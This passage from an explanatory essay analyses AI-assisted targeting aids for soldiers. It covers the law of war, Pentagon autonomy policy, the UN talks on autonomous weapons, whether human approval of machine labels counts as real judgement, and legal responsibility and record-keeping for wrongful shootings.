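The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction requires fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks that can be expected to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. The rules on precautions, in Article 57, require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

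The United States signed but never ratified the protocol, though it accepts many of these rules as customary law. The protocol also requires fighters to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Since 2023, the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has included a similar presumption, which holds unless the available information indicates otherwise.

None of these rules depends on whether someone is armed. A shepherd who carries a rifle to ward off wolves is a civilian, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An enemy soldier asleep without his rifle is normally a lawful target, but one who has dropped it to surrender is not. Even with a perfect weapon detector, a soldier would therefore still need to know whose side a person is on, what he is doing and who is near him to judge whether an attack is lawful.

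The word "feasible" ties the duty to verify to the equipment a soldier has. A soldier who can zoom in or request ten seconds of drone video can verify more than one relying on her eyes alone, so a good headset could raise the legal standard she must meet. In practice, the headset could also lower that standard if commanders come to treat the software's label as the verification. A label that is right 15% of the time, like the weaker detector's in the village, would be poor verification even if it were the only check available.

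These duties apply however the attacker got his information. A soldier who fires because of a red symbol has carried out an attack, and he is bound by the rule of distinction just as if he had used binoculars. Parties to the protocol must also review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. The law is less settled on whether software that only advises counts as a "means", but a state could sensibly include such software in its review of any weapon the software will help aim.

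### Whether US policy covers an adviser

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate". The phrase does not require a person to approve every shot, since a commander might exercise judgement earlier by limiting where and for how long a weapon can operate.

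The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though its software may find, track and identify possible targets, cue them to the operator and time the shot. SMASH closely matches the description of a semi-autonomous weapon.

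A headset that draws brackets also cues possible targets to an operator, but the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system roughly as a weapon and the equipment it needs to be self-sufficient. A rifle works without a headset, so the display alone probably falls outside the directive. If the headset is linked to the rifle's sight, as the IVAS headset was, officials could reasonably treat the headset and rifle as one system. A wrong label endangers the farmer about as much in either case.

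A headset covered by the directive would have to meet its general rules but not undergo the strictest review, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review. Under these rules, the Department of Defense requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, an interface that trained operators readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires the services to certify that operators have had the training to exercise judgement. A headset outside the directive would not have to meet these rules, though other Pentagon testing rules may still apply.

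Whether a drone that takes spoken orders counts as an autonomous weapon could depend on a few words in the order. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a general class, such as a model of tank, is not. A soldier who says "Strike the man I am looking at" has selected an individual, while "Strike anyone armed in that orchard" leaves the drone to select people from a class, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon. Three senior officials would have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense waived the rule for an urgent military need. The main exemptions cover defence against objects such as incoming missiles, or non-lethal force against equipment, so an attack on people would not qualify.

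A drone that can accept both orders would also need the approvals, because the rule covers weapons with both modes. The language model between the soldier and the drone is the weak point, because the soldier might mean one man and the model might pass on an instruction that fits three.

These definitions may not last. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. CSIS, a Washington research institute, would treat the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would make a marking display much harder to exclude. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tighter definitions instead, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous"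 and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to the short deadline and to ask how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons and by "targeting recommendations" from decision-support systems. His question implies that advice can cause wrongful deaths, but the 2023 text covers that risk only when the system giving the advice is part of a weapon.

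NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a report by Bloomberg, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter anticipates a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is a move from level 5 or below to level 6 or above on the ten-level scale. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The chapter and the official's reply can both be true, because the official was describing current systems and the chapter describes future ones. The doctrine covers how US forces as a whole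 choose what to strike, so it does not directly set the rules for a rifleman.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, its member states agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding.

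Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of them could block a proposal. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and limits on the rest.

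The marking display and the SMASH sight would probably both fall outside such an instrument, because the soldier using them picks the person. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) describes the weapons at issue as selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, so that the operator may not know exactly whom they will strike, or when and where. The drone sent to strike "anyone armed in that orchard" would fit this description closely, and the ICRC's proposal would make it illegal.

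Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, also wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Under that wording, a harder case is a weapon that a person controls formally but perhaps not in practice.

### Control in name only

A soldier may formally make the decision to use force and still contribute very little to it. The software determines which people in view are bracketed on her display, its labels influence how she sees them, and in a fight she has only a few seconds to disagree. Critics of AI-assisted targeting argue that her approval is a formality in these conditions, and that when an army says it has "a human in the loop", it is describing a procedure, which doesn't show that she used her own judgement.

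The argument becomes testable if judgement has to make a difference to the result. A soldier who judges each mark should reject wrong marks more often than right ones:

discrimination = share of wrong marks rejected − share of right marks rejected

Discrimination is the percentage of wrong marks a person rejects minus the percentage of right marks they reject, so someone who accepts everything or rejects marks at random scores zero. In the 2023 experiment by Warden and colleagues, students without the picture rejected about 13% of wrong arrows and 11% of right ones, assuming that nearly all of their errors on wrong arrows came from accepting them. Their discrimination was therefore about 2 percentage points, compared with about 23 when they had the picture.

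If soldiers treated the better detector in the village as those students treated the arrow, they would accept about eight of its nine marks on armed people and about four of its five marks on unarmed people. Their checking would add almost no safety beyond what the detector provided. This is a rough estimate because the experiment included few wrong arrows.

The best-known wartime account concerns Israeli targeting in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers about Lavender, software that marked people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was male, although the officers understood the software to be wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.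 No outsider has been able to check the records. The officers worked at desks and were not under fire, so their account suggests that the pressure of having many names to review can be enough to make the reviews cursory.

Other evidence suggests that people need not accept whatever the machine tells them. The West Point cadets, who were good at their task without help, accepted little of the wrong advice they received. The team leader overruled the label because she could check it against a briefing and had time to watch the man move. A person with neither can still refuse to fire, but she has little basis for refusing except a general distrust of the machine, which would lead her to reject correct marks too.

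The phrase "human in the loop" is a poor guide to how much soldiers judge for themselves. Two squads with identical headsets could differ greatly in this, depending on how much time they have, what they know apart from the display, and whether their commander supports a soldier who holds fire.

### What soldiers get wrong without help

Defenders of these systems reply that critics compare the assisted soldier with an ideal one. Unaided soldiers are tired, frightened and see poorly at night, and they sometimes shoot the wrong people. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle, or 24%. If software helps soldiers see who is in front of them, refusing it could lead to more deaths, including those of civilians.

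The Gulf War figure shows that misidentification is a serious problem, but it only weakly supports the case for better sensors, because many of those deaths involved armoured vehicles and aircraft with excellent equipment for their time. Thermal sights let crews find and hit vehicles at distances where the image could not show whose side they were on. Thermal images of people have the same limitation.

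Experiments so far give the reply little direct support. Soldiers at Gardony's simulated checkpoint in 2022 made many errors without help, but marking the approaching man did not make them more accurate. No published trial of a soldier-worn system has compared how often soldiers shoot unarmed people with and without the software's labels. For now, each side has better evidence about the weakness it fears than about the overall effect.

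Even a lower error rate might not mean fewer victims, because

wrongful shootings = number of people fired on × share of them who were not lawful targets

Suppose new equipment cuts the share of a squad's shootings that are wrongful from 10% to 6%. If the squad fires on the same 50 people it would have met anyway, wrongful shootings fall from five to three. But if the equipment also lets the squad find and fire on 100 people instead of 50, wrongful shootings rise from five to six. This second case is a real possibility, because the revised American doctrine expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations", according to NDTV.

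The reply is most convincing where the technology gives the soldier more time. A drone can watch the man by the wall for two minutes without exposing anyone to his rifle, if he has one, so the squad can wait to see whether he digs. A map that shows a friendly patrol behind the building can prevent a shot before the squad has identified anyone. A label that lets the soldier fire a second sooner uses the same sensors but leaves him less time to judge. An army that wants to spare civilians could buy the drone and the map without the label.

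### Answering for a wrongful shooting

Suppose the soldier behind the building comes round the corner, sees a figure where the red symbol is and kills the farmer. An inquiry would start with the soldier because he pulled the trigger. Intentionally attacking a civilian is a war crime, but he believed he was firing at a gunman, and an honest mistake about the facts generally rules out a crime that requires intent. He could still face lesser charges if the mistake was unreasonable, which depends on what he could have known. If his instructors told him that "armed" marks were right nine times in ten, relying on one looks more reasonable than if they had told him the marks were right one time in seven.

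The soldier's commander is responsible for preventing and punishing crimes by subordinates, but that rule does not apply if the soldier committed no crime. The commander may still be at fault for his own choices, for instance if he let soldiers treat a mark as permission to fire, or sent a detector into farmland when its test report covered only desert roads.

The developer set the threshold, chose the training images and decided to hide the score. Suing a military supplier is difficult in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected contractors from many claims over faulty designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This gives a company a reason to report how its detector scores spades, but only if it has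 measured this.

Each of them may have acted defensibly, yet the farmer is dead. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. In practice, people may blame whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because he absorbs the blame for a system he had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The anonymous official who explained the 2001 bombing near Kandahar as a training problem came close to blaming the controller in this way.

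The Department of Defense offers some protection against that outcome. Its definition of a system failure includes "faulty human-machine interaction" alongside human error and software faults, so an inquiry could treat a misleading bracket as a defect in the equipment. But the directive's definition does not apply if the headset is not a weapon system. The department's AI principles also hold personnel responsible for developing and deploying the software, as well as for using it. The state can also owe compensation under Additional Protocol I when its forces break the law, though an honest and reasonable mistake may not count as a breach.

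A headset could record much of what an inquiry needs: the camera frames, the detector's label and score, the threshold, the software version, the symbols on the display, the direction of the soldier's head and eyes, each message and the time of the shot. Compressed video at 2 megabits a second comes to about 65 gigabytes over 72 hours, which fits on a memory card. Because a detector's weights stay fixed on patrol, investigators could run the stored frame through the same version and see whether it labels the spade a weapon again. A language model that turned speech into an order may give a different answer the second time, so the record must include its original output.

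The radio's clock and the rifle's clock have to agree. If the radio's runs a second ahead, a mark that arrived half a second before the shot will be recorded as arriving half a second after it. Someone reading the record could then wrongly conclude that the soldier fired on his own judgement.

With good records, investigators could establish that the red symbol was on the soldier's display for four seconds, that it was based on a score of 0.61 and that the team leader had not deleted it. Even a record of his gaze would not tell them what he understood. They might also judge him too harshly, because he had one look at the scene and they could replay it, enlarged on a steady screen, as often as they liked.

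Programmes must decide to keep such records, and some may not have done so. In October 2026 congressional auditors published a survey of officials from 10 Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The department's guidelines encourage monitoring, but they are a memo and not an instruction. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its 10 posts by February.
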